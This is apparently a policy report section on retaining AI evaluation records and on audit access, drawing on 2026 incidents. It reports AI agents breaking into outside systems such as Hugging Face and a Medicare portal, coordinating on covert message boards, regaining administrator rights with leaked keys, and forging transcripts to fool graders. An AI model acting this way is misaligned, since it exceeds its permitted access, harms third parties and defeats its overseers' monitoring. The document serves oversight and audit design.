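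There had been warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. On 20 April an agent wrote a file to Artifactory, the internal server from which OpenAI's agents installed software. On 12 May an agent left a note there for other agents, and the notes grew into a message board. An internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

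When OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage, which is probably why it could later date the first file to 20 April. If staff had wiped and rebuilt the machine, much of the early history might have been lost. Several of the May events happened in training runs, so a rule limited to test records wouldn't cover them.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a hacking test. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in stored transcripts for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular, the outside company that provided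 the test environment, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

Google's Gemini had a similar accident in another test by Irregular, but the evidence on its timing is weaker. A configuration error gave the model internet access, and it entered the systems of three companies. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, places the test in May and calls it the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest breach was in April. Rankiteo, a site that tracks security incidents, lists Google's confirmation under 19 September. Google may have known about the breach long before confirming it.

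The Medicare case came from an internal evaluation that wasn't a hacking test. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to date the break-in to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

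| Incident | Arose in | Happened | Found | Delay | Records that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hacking test | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days | Alert at OpenAI, stored credentials, Hugging Face's logs |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Hacking tests | From April | 24 July | Up to about 16 weeks | Test transcripts |
| Google's Gemini | Hacking test | May | By 19 September | Up to about 20 weeks | Unclear |
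| Medicare portal | Internal research evaluation | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | Stored runs |

In another case, the useful records belonged to an outsider. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. The Nightingale researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, as was their right, so a developer can't count on outsiders to preserve the evidence of what its models did.

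The delays in the table are a poor guide to how long a problem can stay hidden. The table covers 2026 events found by December 2026, so it can't include any that take more than a year to surface. The delays also depended heavily on when somebody looked. Anthropic found its three cases within about a day, and it started looking because of an accident at another company. Records have to be kept until someone next has a reason to look, and nobody can predict when that will be.

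Short retention periods would have been inadequate even for these incidents. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 90 days, then when its review began it would have had none from before 24 April. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the one from the Medicare run on 19 July, the day before it linked its agents to Hugging Face.

### Gaps and false entries in the logs

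Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had unusually extensive records, but there were still gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. It estimates that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on that board between 7 and 13 July. Part of the gap came from container resets, which returned a test machine to an earlier state and wiped recent activity from the transcript.

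The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing power, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times. A developer could avoid this work by having its software record the time of each action as it happens.

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A broader search later produced 1,196, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report. If OpenAI had kept only the transcripts that first looked relevant, METR would have had to rely on the smaller set.

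Some transcripts were also false in places. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and some found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found such substitutions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. All were small and obvious trials, though METR can't rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, claims that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately saw. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. A developer should therefore also keep any log recorded outside the test machine, so investigators can compare it with the transcript.

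OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents regained administrator rights over the server. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the messages, but can't rule it out. A copy made on 13 July and stored elsewhere would have removed most of that doubt.

### Four ways to count

Suppose a developer tests a model in January 2027, releases it in March 2027 and withdraws it in March 2030. The date on which it may delete the January test records depends on both the length of the period and the event that starts it:

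| Rule | Records may go in | Time left after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Five years from creation | January 2032 | 22 months |
| Five years from withdrawal | March 2035 | Five years |
| Ten years from release | March 2037 | Seven years |
| Until a legal hold ends | Whenever the dispute is over | Depends on the dispute |

If someone misuses the model in February 2030 and the harm comes to light in June 2033, a developer that counted five years from creation could have deleted the test records 17 months earlier. Under the withdrawal rule, investigators would still have 21 months to request them, and under the release rule almost four years.

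Counting the retention period from each record's creation is the easiest rule to automate, because every file has a creation date. It also works for models that a developer never releases. But records from the same assessment expire at different times, so the developer can delete the plan before the record of the decision that relied on it. The period can also end while people are still using the model. If the example model stayed on sale until 2036, the developer could delete its test records four years before sales ended.

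Counting the retention period from a model's release gives every record in the file the same start date. Developers often release a model in stages, perhaps to a few selected organisations in March and to everyone in June. In that case, the period should run from the last stage, because most of the exposure starts then. For a withheld model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which has no release date, the period should run from the decision not to release it.

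Starting the retention period when a model is withdrawn is best for harms that appear late, because the developer then keeps the records for a fixed time after the last use. But "withdrawn" can mean several things. For example, a developer may close a model to customers but let its own staff keep using it. The sensible start date is the last day the developer runs the model for anyone, including itself. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model, so the period would never start.

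A legal hold has no set length and protects only records that still exist. Suppose a victim sues over the example model in June 2034 and the case ends in September 2038. A developer that counted the retention period from withdrawal would still have the records and would have to keep them until the case ended. A developer that counted it from creation could have deleted them 29 months before the lawsuit.

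Somebody also has to decide when a hold begins, and if that person has something to fear from the records, they can be destroyed first, as happened at Arthur Andersen. For AI tests, a technical trigger would be safer than waiting for a lawyer. A developer's software could freeze a test's records automatically whenever someone traces a security alert to that test. When OpenAI's responders linked the alert of 27 June to a test run, they had to weigh the danger against what they would lose by stopping the run. Freezing the run's records would have had almost no downside, so it doesn't need the same justification.

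A rule combining these approaches could require the developer to keep the main file for ten years from release or five years from withdrawal, whichever is later, and longer if a hold applies. The developer of the example model would keep its file until March 2037, or until March 2041 if the model stayed on sale until March 2036.

### Reasons to keep records for years

Some harms take years to appear. A person might get a model's advice on a pathogen in 2029 and not use it until 2033. Stolen passwords and hidden code can also sit unused for a long time. In one of Anthropic's three cases, Claude published a malicious software package that was online for only about an hour, but 15 real systems ran it. Claude then used credentials it had stolen from one of them to go further.

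Lawsuits can come even later, because in many American states the time limit for some claims starts when the victim discovers the injury. The case may then take years. The developer may need the old records as much as the victim does, for example to show that it tested for the danger and had good reason to think the model was safe.

Old records also help to assess newer models. Developers train some models from earlier ones or on text that earlier ones generated, and flaws may pass from one to the next. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model that had driven the attack and the models derived from it. A company can do this only if it knows which models came from the original. If a fault were found in the example model's successor in 2031, the 2027 transcripts could show whether the example model had it too.

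The strongest argument for keeping records for a long time may be their value to research, because researchers can learn more from old transcripts as methods improve. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used newer methods to review millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the attack. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of its material and found that the model made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data when it drew a chart. A better model could reread the same transcripts in 2029 to check METR's conclusions.

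### Reasons to delete them

Leaving sensitive files accessible can create a security risk, as OpenAI learned. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging credentials. Earlier agents had left these files in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read, and the new agents used them to regain administrator access. Deleting the files or moving them to storage that no test agent could reach would have blocked this particular route.

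How long a transcript stays dangerous depends on its subject. A method for breaking into a program loses most of its value once everyone has installed the patch, but a working laboratory method for making a dangerous virus will probably still work in 2037. This suggests deleting biological transcripts earlier than most others, even though biological harms may be among the slowest to appear.

Keeping a record for longer also gives thieves more time to steal it. If the chance of theft were 1 percent a year, the total risk would be about 5 percent over five years and almost 10 percent over ten. Better storage can reduce this risk more than a shorter period can. A developer that cut the yearly chance to 0.2 percent could keep the records for ten years with a total risk of about 2 percent.

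Test records can also contain strangers' data. In four of the runs that Anthropic found, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. Neither the company nor the people in the database had agreed to take part in a test. EU data-protection law generally allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as it needs the data, and possible future research is a weak reason to keep a stranger's details for ten years.

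A developer can delete a transcript and still leave the others verifiable against the root of the hash tree, as long as it keeps the deleted transcript's hash. If someone later produces a copy of the deleted transcript, comparing the copy's hash with the stored one will show whether the copy is genuine. For a short record with personal details, the developer should also delete the random string it added before hashing, so that nobody can recover the details by guessing.

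### What storage costs

Storage cost is a weak reason for deleting text. Assuming four bytes per token, one gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping three copies of that gigabyte for ten years costs $7.20.

 

| What the developer keeps | Size of one copy | Three copies for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Tern-2's 2,000 biology transcripts, 1,000 tokens each | 8 megabytes | 6 cents |
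| 141,006 agent transcripts, 5 million tokens each | 2.8 terabytes | $20,000 |
| A 10-gigabyte snapshot of the test machine for each of those 141,006 runs | 1,400 terabytes | $10 million |
| One billion test and training runs, 1 million tokens each | 4,000 terabytes | $29 million |

The second row uses the number of runs Anthropic reviewed. The transcript length is a guess based on METR's remark that most of its transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Screenshots would add to the total, while compression and cheaper long-term storage would reduce it.

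Snapshots of whole machines take up a lot of storage, so a developer could keep them only for runs that set off an alert. For other runs, it could keep the instructions for rebuilding the machine. Logs of training runs also take up a lot of storage because there are so many of them.

Keeping only a random sample of transcripts would save little money and lose a lot of evidence. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, and four of those six affected the same organisation. A 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance of including at least one of the six runs, but only about a 0.3 percent chance of including a run from each incident.

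Analysing transcripts costs far more than storing them. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. Storing three copies of a 5-million-token transcript for ten years would cost about 14 cents. A narrow search can be much cheaper than METR's analysis, but a developer that wants to save money should still look for savings in how it reads its records before it deletes any.

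### Model weights

How long to keep a model's weights needs a separate decision, because investigators can learn things by running the model that they can't learn from transcripts. An investigator with only the transcripts can see that an agent joined the attack on Hugging Face. With the model, she could also rerun the task with clearer instructions, or with a solvable problem, and see whether it still cheated. METR couldn't do this with the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

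Storing the model's weights is also cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and three copies would cost about $14,000 over ten years. The main concern is theft. Someone who stole the low-refusal variant of Tern-2 could ask it anything, rather than being limited to the 2,000 answers in the biology transcripts.

OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. This is a reasonable way to store old checkpoints in general, since it preserves the model while making it hard to run casually. The developer also needs to keep the software that runs the model. Before moving a checkpoint to restricted storage, the developer should record the model's answers to a few harmless reference questions, so that someone who runs it again in 2034 can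 tell whether it works as it did in 2027.

The developer should keep the low-refusal variant for less time than the checkpoint it came from. If it keeps the checkpoint, the extra training data and the settings, it can build a similar variant again. The new variant won't be identical, so the developer could no longer repeat the biology test exactly, but that seems acceptable in exchange for destroying the most dangerous item in the file.

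### A proposed schedule

The schedule below is a proposal, and no law or standard requires it. "Sealed" means encrypted, inaccessible to any model or test agent, and impossible for one person to open alone. The end dates apply to the model released in March 2027 and withdrawn in March 2030.

| Record | Keep until | End date in the example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plans, internal reports, dissent and the release decision | Ten years from release or five from withdrawal, whichever is later | March 2037 | They are small and explain everything else |
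| Ordinary transcripts, scores, grader logs, prompts and code | The same | March 2037 | They are cheap to store and can answer new questions |
| Transcripts with working exploits | The same, but sealed until patches are in wide use | March 2037 | The danger fades |
| Transcripts with dangerous biological content | Five years from withdrawal, sealed | March 2035 | The danger lasts |
| Strangers' personal data and credentials | The affected organisations and investigators no longer need them | Varies | The people concerned never agreed to the test |
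| Network and machine logs from tests | Five years from creation | January 2032 | They are most useful while the other side still has its logs |
| Logs of training runs in which the model could use tools | Two years from creation | March 2029 at the latest | Trouble can start in training, but the volume is large |
| Tested and released checkpoints | Five years from withdrawal, sealed | March 2035 | Investigators may need to rerun tests |
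| Low-refusal variant | Withdrawal, sealed | March 2030 | The developer can build a similar one |
| Hashes, audit trail and list of deletions | No end date | None | They take up little space and reveal little |

A legal hold would extend any of these periods. If the developer never releases a model, the ten years would run from the decision to withhold it, and the last day of internal use would count as withdrawal.

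The ten-year figure is the easiest to dispute, because the incidents of 2026 show only that a few months is too short, not whether eight years or twelve would be better. Ten years is practical because companies under the EU's code of practice must already keep descriptions of their tests for that long, and a reader could check those descriptions against the transcripts. Two years for training logs is a compromise between the cost of keeping them and the need to allow for delays like the months that OpenAI's message board went without a full investigation. A developer with fewer training runs could easily keep its logs for longer.

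The biological transcripts are the hardest records to set a retention period for. Someone investigating an outbreak in 2036 would badly want them, but under this schedule they would already have been deleted. The investigator would still have the plan, the score for each attempt, the grader's error rates and the reasons for release. Someone who thinks developers can keep sealed storage secure for a decade should prefer to keep these transcripts until March 2037 as well, while someone who doubts it might delete them at withdrawal.

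When a retention period ends, software can propose the deletion, but two people from outside the evaluation team should check for holds before approving it. The list of deletions should record each deleted item and its hash, the rule that allowed the deletion, the date and who approved it. An investigator who finds a transcript missing years later could then check whether it was deleted on schedule or disappeared soon after someone asked about it.

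## Who may inspect the records

As of December 2026, only a developer's own staff can read a complete safety assessment file whenever they want. Outside auditors and evaluators see what the developer has agreed to show them, and US state regulators mostly receive summaries. The European Commission and the courts can demand more, but they are likely to do so only when they already suspect a problem.

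### What each reader can see

| Reader | What they can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | The whole file, chat messages and all staff | They work for the developer |
| Hired auditor | Records and staff covered by the contract | The developer usually chooses and pays them |
| Embedded evaluator | Selected models, transcripts and staff, for weeks or months | The developer decides on the scope |
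| European Commission | Model Reports, other documents on request, and the model itself | It has to know what to ask for |
| American state regulators | Published documents, confidential summaries and incident reports | They have no general right to the file |
| Courts and the parties to a lawsuit | Any relevant record that still exists | Someone has to sue or investigate first |
| The public | System cards and redacted reports | The developer decides what to leave out |

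Internal auditors are employees who check their colleagues' work. They can read Slack messages, open the most dangerous transcripts and talk to anyone without a new confidentiality agreement. But the people they criticise may influence their pay and promotion, so the auditors should report to a committee of the board instead of the head of research.

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. OpenAI's outside assessors can't read Slack messages about those incidents, but the state's lawyers could ask for them. A judge can protect trade secrets by letting only lawyers and experts see them. Discovery is slow, though, and covers only records the developer has kept.

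### From scope to report

Suppose Tern-2's developer hires an auditor in October, three months after the release. They first agree on the claims she will check. "Tern-2 is safe" is too vague to check, but she can check whether the team set the warning score in March, whether the corrected score of 63 percent is right, and whether the advisory group saw that score before making its recommendation. The contract lists these claims, the standard for judging each one, the records and people she may see, and who will receive her report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope as problems emerge and to set their own criteria, instead of only validating an approach the company chose.

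#### The sample

The auditor can't examine every record closely, so she draws a random sample of transcripts. She counts a transcript as defective if it is missing, doesn't match the hash that the developer lodged, or has a score that the grading rules don't support. If 1 percent of the transcripts are defective, each draw has a 99 percent chance of picking a sound one, and the chance that n draws all pick sound ones is 0.99ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5 percent at 299 draws, so she needs 299 draws to have at least a 95 percent chance of finding a defective transcript.

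| Share of records that are defective | Draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the total number of records, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Tern-2's biology test produced only 2,000 transcripts, so 277 are enough if the auditor never draws the same one twice. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every defect she sees. If she notices only 80 percent of them, she needs 373 draws.

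If all 299 sampled transcripts are sound, the inspector can report with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all the transcripts are defective, but not that none are. If one sampled transcript is defective, that limit rises to about 1.6 percent. She should also find out how the defect occurred, because one deliberately altered score matters more than several clerical errors.

The inspector should draw her sample from the full list of run numbers, not from a folder prepared by the developer. A sample from the first, incomplete batch of transcripts that METR received after the Hugging Face attack could have missed most of the evidence. The developer should also lodge the root of its hash tree before she reveals which transcripts she has picked. Otherwise, its staff could alter those transcripts before she reads them.

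Random samples often miss rare events. Of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, an auditor would have had to draw about 55,400 at random to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the six break-in runs. A targeted search is much better for incidents like these. The auditor uses the random sample to judge whether the records are generally reliable, and the targeted search to look for particular kinds of problems.

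Checking 299 short biology answers at ten minutes each would take about 50 hours. Long agent transcripts cost more to check. METR spent roughly $300 on each one after the Hugging Face attack, and at that rate 299 would cost about $90,000.

#### Interviews and re-runs

The auditor then interviews the biologist who found the grading error, the engineer who corrected it, and the advisory group member who wanted a retest of checkpoint 47. She should interview each of them without a manager in the room. She can ask which settings the team tried and dropped, and compare the answers with the logs. She should also ask each person who else she should interview, which helps only if she can talk to those people without waiting for the developer's approval.

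One kind of re-run rescores the stored answers, which tests the grader and requires no access to the model. The other asks the low-refusal variant the same 200 questions again to test whether the original result was typical. With ten attempts at each question, chance should make two complete runs differ by no more than about two percentage points, so a second result of 57% would suggest that the model, the prompts or the grader had changed.

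#### The report

The developer gets a draft of the report and can point out factual errors. The auditor should record every change the developer requests and whether she made it, since it can be hard to tell afterwards whether a request was to correct a date or to soften a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the final report to state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. It should also list the requests for access that the developer refused, so that a reader could tell which claims the auditor checked and found true and which she had no means of checking.

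### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit provides. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company tells her and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the higher levels, she takes less for granted and looks at the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, security, internal use of models and decision-making.

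AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's own statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived her about anything important.

Tern-2's auditor couldn't reach AAL-4 if she had to rely on the developer's assurance that its list of test runs was complete. Run numbers assigned by an independent system, and detailed computing records, would reduce that reliance. The paper calls for access to records of how a company allocates its computing power, as well as to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff.

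Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted its levels. This is a reason to ask for evidence that AAL-2 audits find more problems than AAL-1 audits, though not a reason to dismiss the levels. Nobody has had much chance to collect that evidence.

### Audit laws and pledges

#### Illinois

Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year.

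DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say the audit covers the developer's obligations under the whole act, but the quoted text supports the narrower reading. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, a term the act doesn't define.

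The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly gives any state body a right to the unredacted report. If the auditor found that Tern-2's team had ignored a warning, and the developer redacted that paragraph as a trade secret, the attorney general might have to open an investigation to read it.

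The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. If "a frontier model" means any frontier model, a company that always has one deployed could never delete a report. Levi and colleagues instead read the period as the life of the model plus five years. Under either reading, the rule doesn't require the developer to keep the transcripts that the auditor sampled. Penalties for failing to have an audit reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

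#### California

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under the law, nobody in California may sell or conduct a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state, Mondaq reports. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years. They can't review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would likely impair their judgement. They also can't assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

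The ten-year rule is the best protection that any American AI law gives to audit evidence. But it may apply only to audits of compliance with California law, which are voluntary, and not to the audits that Illinois requires.

The other law, SB 813, lets auditors seek state recognition as independent verification organisations, a more demanding status. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the company's audit by such an organisation is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If a company cites its audit in court, the other side will probably ask what the auditor examined, and the supporting documents would often show that better than the audit report.

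Newsom brought several deadlines forward nine days later. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to set up the registry of auditors and begin registering them. Mondaq gives the registry deadline as May in one place and December in another, but the order sets it in December.

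The order also asked for advice on placing verifiers inside developers' laboratories. The resulting recommendations, published in November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. None of this is law yet. The most important detail of a future law for anyone who wants to check an assessment file would be whether verifiers must give the state unredacted findings.

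#### The European Commission

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation a developer has drawn up and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents aren't enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

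The Commission could therefore ask for all 2,000 of Tern-2's biology transcripts, provided the developer still had them. A developer that refuses information or access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. Neither article mentions compulsory interviews with staff, so the Commission may depend more on written records than a good auditor would.

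#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a bipartisan bill that would create audits at the federal level. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, CBS News reported that OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

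One of the bill's two tiers covers "large" developers, those that over three years have revenue above $50 million and spend at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending test would cover most of the well-funded laboratories with little to sell, which the state laws miss. Each large developer would need a yearly audit of its compliance with its own safety framework. The auditor would have access to all the materials, records, staff and systems reasonably needed for the audit. The audit report would have to name the people who did the work, describe their methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

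It is unclear whether the government would see the full audit report. Under one clause, a redacted copy goes to the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Commerce Department. Another clause requires a developer that redacts any publication to send the same official an unredacted copy.

A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess it continuously and report at least every six months. The government and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. Each report would have to describe any material limit on access. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the organisation would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary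 of Commerce.

Verifiers could lose their licences if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That gives them a strong reason to put doubts in writing, but it may also lead them to report so many that readers stop paying attention.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, so the federal audit requirement would replace the only one a state has enacted.

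#### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees their reports. National Law Review points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no standards for an auditor's independence or methods, and doesn't require companies to publish audit reports.

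| Measure | Who must have an outside check | Where the full findings go |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | The developer |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody | The auditor keeps them for ten years |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Any covered model that the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Large developers, with a licensed verifier for very large ones | The verifier's reports go to the Commerce Department |
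| White House Accord, voluntary | The six signatories | An independent board committee |

### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices for weeks or months. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that such evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Ten days later, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that it had named no partner and set no terms of access. In November it announced four agreements:

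| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish its findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

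OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows assessors to examine checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and to interview researchers, depending on the assessment. It also includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Outsiders have normally had less access. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR worked mostly through a programming interface and with answers that OpenAI supplied.

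Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce controls the rest of its report and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack ran partly on such a model, so the public might not learn of a similar problem from this assessment.

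Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research also works under strict limits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's computers, keep a record of formal conversations, and can discuss confidential matters only with approved employees. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons.

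Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the approved list. Mowshowitz thinks the four groups are credible and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

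The dispute became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of a model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. He said the assessors have the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff. According to Infobae, Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports the same concern.

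Neither side has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so an outsider can't yet tell who is right. It would help to keep a shared log that records the date of each request, the item requested, the reason, OpenAI's answer and the date of any access. If Apollo had asked for records of internal use on 1 December and OpenAI had refused on 3 December, both sides would at least agree that this had happened. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the limits of its work publicly, so Apollo could probably publish much of such a log.

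OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". Their fears don't establish why OpenAI fired them, but the dismissals could still affect interviews, because employees who think they might lose their jobs for being candid will tell an auditor less. The Illinois law bans retaliation against covered employees who disclose violations of the act, but it may not protect someone who tells an auditor about a weak test that broke no rule.

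### Confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to limit who reads their records, which can include dangerous laboratory advice, hacking methods, strangers' personal data and training methods that a competitor would pay well for. Still, Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under carefully controlled terms.

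A developer can usually restrict how an auditor reads a record without refusing access. Tern-2's auditor might read the biology transcripts in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection, with only her team's biologist present. Sampling also limits disclosure, since 277 transcripts contain about a seventh of the dangerous material.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers stop auditors from copying, keeping or removing materials, and restrict their note-taking. An auditor who leaves with nothing can't later show how she reached her conclusion, and she might struggle to comply with California's ten-year rule. If she leaves her workpapers with the developer, she relies on the company she audited to preserve them. The Act doesn't resolve this problem. Storing a sealed copy with a regulator or another custodian, and letting the auditor keep a hash of it, would protect both the developer's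 secrets and the evidence.

Redactions need a similar check. A developer that blacks out half a page may be hiding a dangerous protocol or an embarrassing finding, and readers can't tell which. An auditor who has seen the whole page could certify that the redactions don't change the report's meaning, or state which conclusions they affect. Transluce can do part of this, since it can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

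### Who pays the auditor

Companies normally pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for other services. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could pay an auditor but couldn't make the fee depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other.

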